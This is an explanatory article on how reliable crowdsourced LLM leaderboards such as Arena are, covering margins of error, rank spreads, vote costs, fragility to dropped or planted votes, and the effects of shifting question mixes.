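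The opponents' scores are uncertain too. A model's own votes do not remove that uncertainty, so it matters most for models that already have tens of thousands of votes. In Arena's list, a Meta model from the Llama 3 generation has a margin of ±4 on 156,876 votes, while an Anthropic model has ±2 on 153,897. The makeup of each model's battles may explain the difference.

Style control, Arena's statistical adjustment for answer length and formatting, is a less likely cause of the wide intervals. It estimates extra quantities from the same votes, which could widen the intervals, but in Arena's list without the adjustment, one model still has ±4 on 71,020 votes and another ±3 on 83,454.

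The method of computing the intervals probably doesn't explain the whole difference either. Arena uses the sandwich estimator, which is based on the actual scatter of the votes around the fitted model, so it remains valid when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry pattern exactly. In LMSYS's simulations, it gave narrower intervals than the bootstrap in large samples.

Even identical models will get different scores. In a case that Arena describes, the same model was entered twice and scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points. Margins that wide correspond to only several hundred votes per entry, and chance could easily produce a 15-point difference.

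### Raw rank and rank spread

A model's own place in the order of scores is its raw rank. Arena finds the two ends of its rank spread by counting intervals:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of this model's interval.

Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1511 ± 6 in mid-November, an interval of 1505 to 1517. Its raw rank was 3, but its best rank was 1 because no other model's interval lay entirely above 1517. Seven others reached above 1505 before rounding, so its rank spread was 1 to 8.

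LMArena introduced this system in November 2025. The ranking method that LMSYS described in 2024 reported only each model's best possible rank, so several models could tie for first. This guarded against ranking a model too low but not against ranking it too high.

The rank spread is conservative for comparing just two models. Carbon was 15 points ahead of Muse Wonder, with a margin of error of about 12 on that gap, so a direct test separates them. Their intervals still overlap because their individual margins add up to 16. For two models with equal margins, it takes twice as many votes to stop their intervals from overlapping as it does for the interval of the gap to exclude zero.

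Arena also describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even stricter standard for separating them. Carbon's spread was 1 to 3 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 3 to 10, so the two count as tied, even though Carbon's whole interval lay above Opus 5.5's.

A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once, so some models can appear to differ by chance. Fifteen models form 105 pairs. If all fifteen were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 95% level would still separate about five pairs. A standard correction divides the 5% error allowance among all the pairs. For the same gap, it requires about 3.2 times as many votes with 15 models and about 6.5 times as many with all 427.

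LMSYS noted in 2024 that a ranking technically needs wider intervals that hold for all models at once, and it published both these and the ordinary intervals, which hold for one model at a time. LMArena's later worked example uses the ordinary kind, with margins of 1.96 standard errors. The overlap rule is strict, which partly makes up for the narrower intervals.

The model with the highest score has often had good luck as well. If ten equally good models each had a margin of ±10 points, the highest score would average about 8 points above their true strength. More votes reduce this error, but adding more models of similar strength increases it.

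Scores are even more crowded below the leaders. In mid-November, the models ranked 9th to 51st scored between 1497 and 1470, with an average gap of about 0.6 points between neighbours. Separating two models that close would take more than a million direct votes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a raw rank of 24 and a margin of ±10, had a rank spread of 9 to 50.

### Smaller categories and short lives

People who want a model for one kind of work may prefer a ranking based only on relevant questions, but its margin then depends only on the votes in that category. Carbon had a margin of ±10 with 4,273 votes overall, and ±25 with the 605 of those votes that fell in one of Arena's smaller categories. Narrowing the category margin to ±10 would take about six times as many votes, both in the category and overall, if the question mix stayed the same.

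Large categories also have too few votes to separate two models when the gap is small. Arena's category for software and IT services contained 3,086,586 votes on November 22, 2026, a third of the total, and Carbon led it by 1 point. Establishing a 1-point lead through a common pool of opponents would take over 900,000 votes for each of the two models.

Separating two models within a single language is even harder. In LMSYS's data from January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and every other language had less than 2%. Suppose 2% of a model's votes are in German. Separating two models 20 points apart through a common pool takes about 2,300 German votes per model, so each needs about 116,000 votes in all. Only a few models on the leaderboard have that many.

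Models also have limited time to collect votes before newer versions arrive. According to Arena's changelog, Claude Fable 5 joined the text leaderboard on June 10, 2026, and Fable 5.1 followed on September 2. Fable 5.2 was listed by November 22. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on the leaderboard for less than three weeks when Arena added Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Comparing the September table with 凤凰网's table from ten weeks later shows how fast votes arrive:

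| Model | Early September | Mid-November | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 5,125 | 62,675 | 57,550 |
| Kimi K3 | 18,090 | 41,402 | 23,312 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,906 | 20,511 | 17,605 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 60,103 | 64,260 | 4,157 |

At Fable 5.1's rate of about 1,760 votes a week, collecting the 58,000 needed to separate models 4 points apart would take 33 weeks, longer than the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Gemini 3.8 Flash would need ten weeks. Arena can collect votes faster for selected models, but that leaves fewer battles for other matchups.

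Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows new and leading models to appear in battles more often, and allows Arena to retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, enough for a margin of about ±20 points. The developer must keep the model available for at least 30 days after launch. A model that collected votes at Fable 5.1's rate would have about 7,500 after 30 days, enough for a margin of ±7 or 8 points.

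### What the votes would cost

*MixEval* (2024), which proposes a cheaper automatic test, estimated the cost of ranking GPT-3.5 Turbo on Chatbot Arena at about $2,936. The estimate used the number of votes the model had received, the cost of generating both answers in each battle, and a price of $0.05 per vote based on Amazon's crowdsourcing service, Mechanical Turk.

Five cents a vote is very little for careful work. When LMSYS had graduate students check a sample of battles, using a search engine to verify facts, each comparison took three to five minutes. At four minutes each, $0.05 a vote pays 75 cents an hour. Paying $15 an hour would cost $1 a vote.

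Arena lists a median cost per task of $0.05 for Carbon and $0.03 for Argon, so generating both answers for a typical battle costs about 8 cents. The table applies these costs to the number of direct battles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, assuming that 76% of battles end in a decisive vote.

| Gap in points | Battles | Generating the answers | Votes at $1 each | Voters' time at 4 minutes each |
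|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | $40 | $500 | 33 hours |
| 20 | 3,100 | $250 | $3,100 | 210 hours |
| 10 | 12,500 | $1,000 | $12,500 | 830 hours |
| 4 | 78,000 | $6,200 | $78,000 | 5,200 hours |

These figures are rough because a median understates the average if a few tasks are very expensive, and many volunteers surely spend less than four minutes on a vote. More expensive models can also change the balance. A battle between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 costs about 70 cents by Arena's medians, so the answers alone for 78,000 battles would cost about $55,000.

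Arena's volunteers write the questions and judge the answers for free, but somebody still has to pay for generating the answers and running the platform. At $1 per vote, the 9.2 million votes on the text leaderboard would have cost $9.2 million, and at four minutes per vote they would represent about 616,000 hours of work. Few organizations would pay that much to rank chatbots, although choosing questions and matchups carefully can reduce the number of votes needed.

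### Errors that more votes don't remove

These calculations cover only chance error. Suppose one model gains 10 points because voters like its formatting, though its answers are no better. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error is about ±20, too wide to detect the gain. With 100,000 votes, the margin is about ±2, and the gain looks like a firmly established difference in quality.

Lee also calculates what happens when votes are not fully independent. If every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.001, an unlimited number of votes is no more precise than 1,000 independent ones, and the margin of error never falls below about 22 points. Lee found almost no extra error from votes on the same question in Arena's data, but few questions recur there, and that check would not detect a tendency shared by all voters.

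Collecting votes faster can also change the mix of questions behind the scores. When Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats in May 2026, it reported that the extra votes tightened the intervals, but also that questions had become longer and harder, with more coding and instruction following.

Even if all voters are honest and independent, a single vote from each may not be enough to find the model that serves people best on average. Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer A and choose it 73% of the time, while the other 30% strongly prefer B and choose A only 5% of the time. A wins about 53% of the votes, a lead of 18 Elo points. But if strength of preference is measured on the Bradley-Terry scale, the first group favours A by 174 points and the second favours B by 521, so B leads by 35 points on average across users.

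A million new voters would confirm A's 53% without revealing how strongly each group felt. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to recover the average strength of preference by having the same person repeat a comparison on the same task. It proves that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the gap between the models, so it rises slowly as the gap shrinks.

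The proof assumes that each repeated vote is independent, but a person who sees the same two answers again may repeat their first verdict. Arena's early data contained few repeats of any kind, since about 240,000 votes came from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

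## Can a handful of votes change who comes first?

In one set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes (0.003%) changed which model ranked first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the top ranks hold when a tiny share of votes is removed, chosen to change those ranks the most. The two leading models were almost exactly tied to begin with, so a very small change was enough to reorder them.

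### How to find the votes that matter most

Nobody can test every combination of votes, because there are more than 10<sup>194</sup> ways to remove 57 votes from a set this large, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026). Huang and colleagues therefore estimate the influence of each vote separately. Every vote starts with a weight of 1. They calculate how fast the gap between two models' scores would change if one vote's weight fell slightly, and assume the gap would keep changing at that rate until the weight reached 0.

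If the opponents' scores stay fixed, removing one vote changes a model's strength by about

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{y - p}{\sum p(1-p)}$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model won and 0 if it lost, $p$ is its estimated chance of winning, and the sum covers all the model's battles. The numerator is the surprise, as in Elo's updating rule. Suppose a model has had 2,000 battles, nearly all against equals. Removing a loss to an equal raises its score by 0.17 points, while removing a loss to a model it had a 90% chance of beating raises it by 0.31 points.

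The program removes the votes with the most influence on the gap, then refits all the scores exactly. To test the top five, it compares models inside the group with models outside it, starting with the closest pairs. This took under three minutes on a personal computer for data of this size.

The method refits the ranking exactly, so every change it reports is real, and anyone can reproduce it by deleting the listed votes. But the method can miss fragile rankings, because several votes may have a large effect together even if none stands out alone, a problem called masking. For the same reason, a smaller set of votes than the one reported might be enough to change the order.

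### Two surprising defeats

The two leaders were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, with GPT-4-1106-preview first and GPT-4-0125-preview second. (The paper gives the order both ways, but both removed votes were losses by the 0125 version, so removing them could only have moved it up.)

In one of these battles, a user asked how to package Python classes so that others could install them, and preferred Vicuna-13B's answer, which broke off mid-sentence, to GPT-4's. In the other, a computer science student asked for ideas for challenging C++ projects and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's answer clearly better each time.

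Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better. But the method favours surprising results, so the votes it finds will tend to look like mistakes even when they aren't. A model with a 90% chance of winning should lose one battle in ten. Deleting only those losses would make the model look stronger than it is.

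### Other leaderboards

Huang and colleagues ran the same test on several other sets of votes. MT-bench, last in the table, has 80 questions designed to separate models on skills such as maths, reasoning and writing. Its human judges were experts, mostly graduate students.

| Votes | Judge | Removed to change the leader | Total | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
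| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (images) | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

Rankings based on LLM judges were about as fragile as those based on human votes. The human-judged ranking was easier to overturn on Chatbot Arena, and the LLM-judged ranking on MT-bench.

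Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and two other differences help to explain the result. MT-bench has only six models, so each one takes part in a third of the battles on average. Chatbot Arena has 64 models in this data, and most of its 57,477 votes don't involve the leading ones. As a share of the average model's battles, the votes removed come to about 0.1% on Chatbot Arena and 8% on MT-bench. The ratio between those shares is still large, but it is about a tenth of the ratio in the table.

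The size of the lead matters too. When Huang and colleagues removed one of the two GPT-4 versions from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. When they removed the second- to fifth-ranked models, it required 63. The crowd and its questions were the same, but the leader no longer had a close rival. Close rivals also make sports rankings fragile. In a ranking of basketball teams based on 109,892 NBA games, removing 17 changed the leader.

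### What the test adds to the margin of error

Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77 of the trials. For every other set of votes, the leader of that set stayed first in all 100. Random removals mostly cancel out because they include wins for both models, whereas worst-case removal takes only votes that favour the same one.

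The random trials also show how small the lead was. Losing a random 1% of the votes typically shifts the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error. Since the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials, the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors, well below the 1.96 needed to separate two models. A reader who checked the confidence intervals would therefore already have considered the two models tied.

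Removing seven well-chosen votes would also erase a 2-point lead for the model with 2,000 battles, but that lead is already much smaller than the model's margin of error of ±15 points.

Worst-case removal can still add information that the interval doesn't, because it measures the size of a lead rather than the strength of the evidence for it. In a direct matchup, a 10-point lead means that one model wins 51.4% of the votes. Removing 2.9% of the votes, all wins for the leader, cancels that lead whether there were a thousand votes or a million. In their conference slides, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. Removing 1% of the votes cancels a lead of about 3.5 points, so a 3-point lead based on a million votes would be questionable by this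 rule even though it would be far too large to be explained by chance.

Huang and colleagues repeated their test on a ranking based on confidence intervals, like the one LMArena reported, in which several models could share a rank. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, let another model into the group sharing first place. Confidence intervals therefore don't remove the problem completely, because any rule with a sharp cutoff will have some models close to it, and a few votes can move them across.

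Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) checked the same 57,477 votes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. Their search changed the leader by removing five votes or by reversing three. They also set a stricter test, in which the lower model had to rise until its whole interval lay above the other's. Across their datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average, though their intervals were approximate. On WebDev Arena, they had to remove 179 votes to change the leader, while Huang and colleagues had to remove 18. Details of the fit may account for part of that difference, but this kind of search also doesn't always find the smallest set.

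### Careless voters

Voters who click without reading are a more ordinary worry than votes disappearing in the worst possible pattern, which doesn't happen by accident. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) simulated careless voting by replacing some of the same Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and tracking the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13B rose five places, Mistral-7B fell five, and Llama-2-7B didn't move.

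Random votes shrink the gaps between models. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of careful votes between them. If a tenth of the votes are random, it wins 62.6%, and its lead falls to about 90 points. This alone would leave most of the order unchanged. The changes in rank are probably due more to chance, since Llama-2-13B fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, so their scores were already imprecise.

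Nobody knows what share of Arena's votes are careless. Individual careless votes are hard to identify because careful people disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time. The students' agreement scored between −0.12 and 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would remove many careful voters. Zhao and colleagues think looking at all of a person's votes together would work better, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall.

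### Planted votes

Dishonest votes do more damage than careless ones because they all push in the same direction. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, each of three models rose by at least four places when 10% of votes were dishonestly cast in its favour.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study that involved Chatbot Arena's developers, estimated how many planted votes it would take to change ranks on a simulated leaderboard with 1.7 million real votes:

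| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Planted votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 |
| 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 |

The 696 votes are only 0.04% of the total, but 3.5% of the model's own votes. An attacker would also have to go through about 45,000 battles to move the model from second to first, because many of them wouldn't include it.

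*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar record of votes and found a more efficient strategy that could raise a model's rank with hundreds of planted votes. With 20,000, the target models rose about ten places on average.

The newest estimate, from *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), is that many models in a set of about 100,000 Arena votes could gain two or three places if less than 2% of the votes were dishonest. Models near the top were harder to move. The number of dishonest votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so Fleisig and colleagues expect Arena's text leaderboard, which has millions of votes, to be harder to manipulate than its smaller leaderboards.

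That protection is weaker for new models, which start with no votes. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was 4 points behind the leader and had 20,779 votes. By the formula above, about 240 extra wins would close that gap, whether the votes were honest, careless or planted.

All these attacks were simulations. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena reported that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard, though a successful attempt might have gone unnoticed. It already used bot detection, limits on the number of votes and checks for unusual voting patterns, and it was adding logins and more tests that a voter is human. But in October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past the bot detection, all of them ties to avoid favouring any model.

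Defences of this kind mainly make cheating more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack would cost about $440 on a platform with no defences. Discounting repeated questions would add roughly $2.20 per battle, or about $99,000 for the 45,000 battles needed to move the second model into first place. Checks on voting patterns can catch crude attacks but are less effective against someone who imitates ordinary voters.

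Stricter filters can also harm the ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote in which a model with more than a 70% chance of winning had lost. This reduced their best attack's gain from about ten places to six or seven. The filter would also discard honest upsets, making strong models look stronger than they are.

Checks on voters also miss changes in rank that come from the choice of questions. In simulation, Fleisig and colleagues raised models by up to 15 places using only honest votes, by adding battles on the kinds of questions that suited each model.

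### First place and the top ten

A place in the top ten can be as fragile as first place. In the Chatbot Arena data, removing a single vote swapped the 10th and 11th models, Gemini Pro and Mixtral 8x7B. Changing which models were in the top five required removing three votes, and changing the top three required removing 29. The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the models on either side of the cutoff, not on the cutoff's rank.

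A model's place in the top ten is much more certain when it ranks well above the cutoff. In mid-November 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder had a rank spread of 1 to 8, so even its worst rank was in the top ten. Gemini 4 Carbon's first place was less certain, because its 4-point lead was well within its margin of error. Tenth place meant little, because the models ranked 9th to 51st were all within 27 points of one another. These votes alone gave no good reason to prefer the 10th model to the 12th.

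## What happens when models are judged on different questions?

Two equally good models can get very different scores if they face the same opponent on different kinds of questions.

Suppose models A and B are equally good on every question. Each beats a third model, C, in 80% of coding battles and 50% of ordinary chat battles. Coding makes up 80% of A's battles with C but only 20% of B's, and the rest are ordinary chat. A then wins 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of its battles with C, and B wins 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%.

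The Bradley-Terry fit puts A 182 points above C and B 42 points above C. If A and B are never compared directly, A appears to lead B by 140 points, and the fit predicts that A would win 69% of battles between them. A would actually win 50%, and more votes of the same kind would not correct the error.

Direct battles between A and B shrink the false gap, because each model wins half of them whatever the questions are. But the fit also has to match the results against C, so the gap doesn't disappear:

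| Direct battles for every 1,000 in each matchup with C | A's false lead over B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 140 points |
| 100 | 114 points |
| 1,000 | 43 points |
| 4,000 | 14 points |

### What random assignment balances

Arena mostly avoids this problem by choosing models at random. The rule that LMSYS described in 2024 favours some pairs over others, but the choice doesn't depend on what the user typed. All the models available on a given day therefore get questions from the same stream, and each matchup gets the same share of coding questions on average.

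Matchups with few votes still get an uneven mix of questions by chance. The text leaderboard has about 102 votes per possible matchup on average. If a quarter of all questions are about coding, the coding share in a matchup with that many votes will usually fall between about 17% and 33%. The confidence interval allows for this imbalance, which shrinks as votes accumulate.

Differences caused by timing don't fade in the same way. Random assignment balances questions only among models that are available at the same time. A model that Arena retired in 2024 and one that joined in 2026 received questions from different users about different things.

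Uneven sampling makes the timing of votes matter more. Arena shows the best and newest models more often because, according to LMArena's *two year celebration*, users want frequent access to the best models and early access to new ones. A new model may therefore collect many of its votes around its launch, when the questions can be unusual. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* found that users often try a new model on questions that language models are known to get wrong, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". Such questions were especially common in the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o.

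Many users ask a question, vote, and then put the same question to a new pair of models on the same day. This helps to balance the questions by spreading identical ones across several matchups.

### Weighting matchups equally

Arena corrects for frequent matchups by weighting each battle by $1/P(a)$, where $P(a)$ is the probability that the platform draws the pair $a$. In effect, this fits the rankings as if every pair met equally often.

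This corrects for how often two models meet but not for what users ask them. In the example, weighting the three matchups equally gives A a false lead of 43 points whether there are 100, 1,000 or 4,000 direct battles, because 80% of the questions in A's battles with C are still about coding. With 4,000 direct battles, weighting raises the error from 14 points to 43. If A and B never meet, the false lead stays at 140 points even with weighting.

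Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, an unweighted fit gives more influence to the pairs of models that are compared most often. Two platforms with the same models, users and questions could then produce different rankings just because they sample pairs differently, however many votes they collect. Weighting the votes to correct for pair frequency removes that difference. But they assume a fixed mix of questions, and Arena's mix changes.

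Weighting by kind of question would fix the problem in the example. If coding counted for half of each matchup, A and B would both beat C 65% of the time and get the same score. This works only if each model has answered enough questions of every kind, so it cannot help a model that left before users began asking a particular kind.

### What people ask

In mid-2025, more than a third of the questions on Arena counted as hard and about a quarter involved coding, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*:

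| Kind of question | Share |
|---|---|
| Hard | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Following detailed instructions | 21.0% |
| Conversation with several turns | 17.8% |
| Long question | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Maths | 6.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can belong to several categories.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, found that the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the platform added a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

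Topics have changed too, though some of the apparent change comes from how LMArena labels questions. It uses language models to sort them into categories, and it reported that switching models largely explained a sharp fall in the share of questions labeled as instruction following. In its tests, the old classifier found 89% of the questions that belonged in this category, but only 57% of the questions it put there belonged. The new classifier found 70% of the questions that belonged, and 89% of those it put there belonged. At those rates, the switch alone would cut the category in half. The same calculation for hard questions gives an increase of about 20%, so the new classifier may also explain some of their reported growth.

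Many questions are trivial or repeated. About 2.1% of those from May to December 2024 were some version of "hi", and on a typical day about a quarter of all questions resembled one from an earlier day. Singh and colleagues studied 197,217 one-question conversations that their own company's models received through the platform between November 2024 and April 2025. Filtering out duplicates and near-duplicates would have removed about 20% of them on average, and 26.5% in March 2025. Word-for-word copies of 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again in January.

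In May 2024, LMSYS introduced a filter that kept at most 25 copies of each of the roughly 1,000 most frequently repeated questions, which were mostly greetings. Topics are uneven among the other questions too. Singh and colleagues cite the example of an early set of about 33,000 conversations, in which dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

Changes to the website also alter what models have to answer. Since 2025, users have been able to ask a follow-up question after voting. A new pair of models then continues the conversation, with the winning answer in its history. About 30% of votes in the mid-2025 data came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. LMArena found that Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model.

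In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, which changed the mix of questions again. Models no longer on Arena by then were not judged on any of those questions.

Most of these changes are gradual, and their effect on scores is probably modest. If a model is 50 points stronger on coding than on everything else, increasing coding's share by 10 percentage points adds about 5 points to the model's score. That is far less than the 140 points in the example, but Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by only 7 points on November 22, 2026.

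### Retired models and new questions

Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when a platform retires a model while the mix of questions is changing. They gave four models, A to D, different strengths on two kinds of task. For example, B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first kind, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. They ran the simulation once with all four models taking part throughout and once with D removed after the first 1,000 battles.

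When D was removed, B and C ranked higher than they did when all four models stayed, and A and D ranked lower. B's lead over D depends on the kind of task. On an even mix, B would beat D 55% of the time, a lead of 35 points, but on the first kind of task alone it would lead by 382 points. If D is removed before the second kind becomes common, the record contains many of its defeats and few of the battles it would have won. Those defeats also affect the scores of A and C, because the fit estimates all the scores together.

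The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted Arena's. Few real models are likely to go from winning 90% of battles against an opponent to winning 20% when the topic changes. Arena also has hundreds of models, so each one has less influence than in a group of four. And the ranking with all four models is "true" only for someone who wants the mix of tasks in those 2,000 battles.

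On Arena, comparisons between models from different years are probably the most vulnerable to differences in questions. Today's leading models are on the site at about the same time and are judged on much the same questions, but a model from 2023 is connected to them only through a chain of models whose periods on the site overlapped.

If the models split into two groups with no battles between them, there is no way to tell from the votes how far apart the groups are. The same is true if one group wins every battle against the other. In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, Singh and colleagues restricted which pairs could meet, and four of the seven models ended up in the wrong order. The ranking was correct when every pair could meet. They warn that retiring models could split Arena's record in this way but do not show that it has happened. As long as the groups stay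 connected, having few battles between them mainly widens the margin of error.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones. Marking a model as retired doesn't update its score for new questions, however. The reply covers other parts of the study but not the retirement simulation.

Bringing old models back temporarily, as LMSYS did with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, would update their scores. Doing this regularly with a few retired models from each period would show how much their scores depend on when they were available, though some users would get an outdated model.

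If a model received votes anonymously before its release, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, partly because users' questions may change after the launch.

### Separate rankings for different questions

Arena also publishes leaderboards for particular kinds of question, and fits each one separately. In the example, a coding leaderboard would rate A and B equally, since both beat C 80% of the time on coding. Separate leaderboards remove the largest source of imbalance, though questions within a category can still differ.

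The platform added a leaderboard for hard questions in May 2024. To build it, a language model checked more than a million questions against seven criteria, such as whether a question is specific, needs specialist knowledge or involves solving a problem (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*). Questions that met at least six criteria, about 20% of the total, counted as hard. A request for the exact recipe of a nutrient solution for growing lettuce in water met six, while "Hello" met none. The language model only sorted the questions, and the scores still came from users' votes.

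The new leaderboard separated models that had looked similar. Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about level with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on English questions overall but fell well below it on the hard ones. Claude 3 Opus moved past Meta's larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

In November 2025, the platform added a leaderboard for expert questions, which require deep reasoning and make up 5.5% of the total. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares two models that were nearly tied overall, Grok 4.1 with 1465 points and Claude Opus 4.5 with 1460. Those scores gave Grok about a 51% chance of winning a battle against Opus. On expert questions, Opus led by 105 points, 1545 to 1440, which gave it a 65% chance.

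Across 139 models, LMArena also found that the median model that reasons at length before answering scored 15 points higher on the expert leaderboard than on the general one, while the median for other models was 9 points lower. The two leaderboards are fitted separately, so a single model's change partly reflects where each scale is set, but this offset cancels out in the 24-point difference between the groups. People who ask expert questions may also judge answers differently from other voters, so the questions alone may not explain the difference.

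Rankings for software questions differ less at the very top but more further down. These are the ranks on Arena's overall text leaderboard and its leaderboard for software and IT services on November 22, 2026:

| Model | Overall rank | Software rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 132 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Instant) | 121 | 82 |
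| Granite 4.2 3B | 305 | 261 |

A small change in score can move a model many ranks, because scores in the middle of the list are close together. In early November 2026, the models ranked 95th and 132nd on Arena's leaderboard for hard questions in English were 19 points apart.

Gaps in points are more informative. Carbon led MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a much cheaper model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, by 46 points overall but by only 20 on software questions. At those gaps, MiMo would win about 43% of battles against Carbon on the overall mix and 47% on software. Software questions make up a third of the overall mix, so Carbon's lead on the other two thirds must be roughly 59 points.

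Ranks within a category can also be very uncertain. The leader on the hard English leaderboard was ahead by 1 point, but its score, based on 1,022 votes, had a margin of error of ±19. A Xiaomi model in 15th place had a rank spread of 1 to 62. Sargent and colleagues found that even the first-ranked model on Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026 had a rank spread of 1 to 29.

Category definitions can change. In October 2025, Arena narrowed its coding category to exclude questions that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks. It also applied the new rule to old votes, so coding scores could change without any new votes.

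### Which mix should a general ranking use?

Arena's overall ranking uses whatever mix of questions its visitors submit, after filtering, so it reflects what people wanted to ask on the site. But these visitors aren't typical of everyone who uses language models. Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards software developers. They also note that in 2025 the platform limited questions to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many long documents.

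People in different jobs ask models for different things. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 580,000 questions and 100,000 battles from Showdown, a rival platform run by the company Scale. People in science and engineering mainly wanted help solving problems, while lawyers often wanted help with drafting. Profession also affected which models people preferred.

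A modest change in the mix of questions can put a different model ahead. Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points when 5.5% of questions were expert-level, which implies a lead of about 11 points on the other questions. Opus would lead if expert questions made up more than about 10% of the mix, and no statistical test can determine whether the right share is 5% or 15%.

Giving every category equal weight would not solve the problem either, because splitting coding into web pages and databases would double its influence, even if users' questions and votes stayed the same.

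A fixed, published mix of questions would be a better basis for a general ranking than the current mix. If the share of each language and kind of question stayed the same, scores would no longer move just because users had turned to other topics. Arena could revise the mix on announced dates and publish scores under both the old and new versions.

Giving more weight to rare questions makes scores less precise. Raising the weight of expert questions from 5.5% to 20% would require about 40% more votes for the same margin of error, and raising it to 50% would require nearly five times as many votes as the original mix.

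Readers can use the category leaderboards to estimate how models would rank on their own mix of questions. For someone whose questions are 90% about software, Carbon's lead over MiMo is about 24 points instead of 46. MiMo also costs about a fifth as much per task, by Arena's median figures.

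## Whose preferences does one overall ranking describe?

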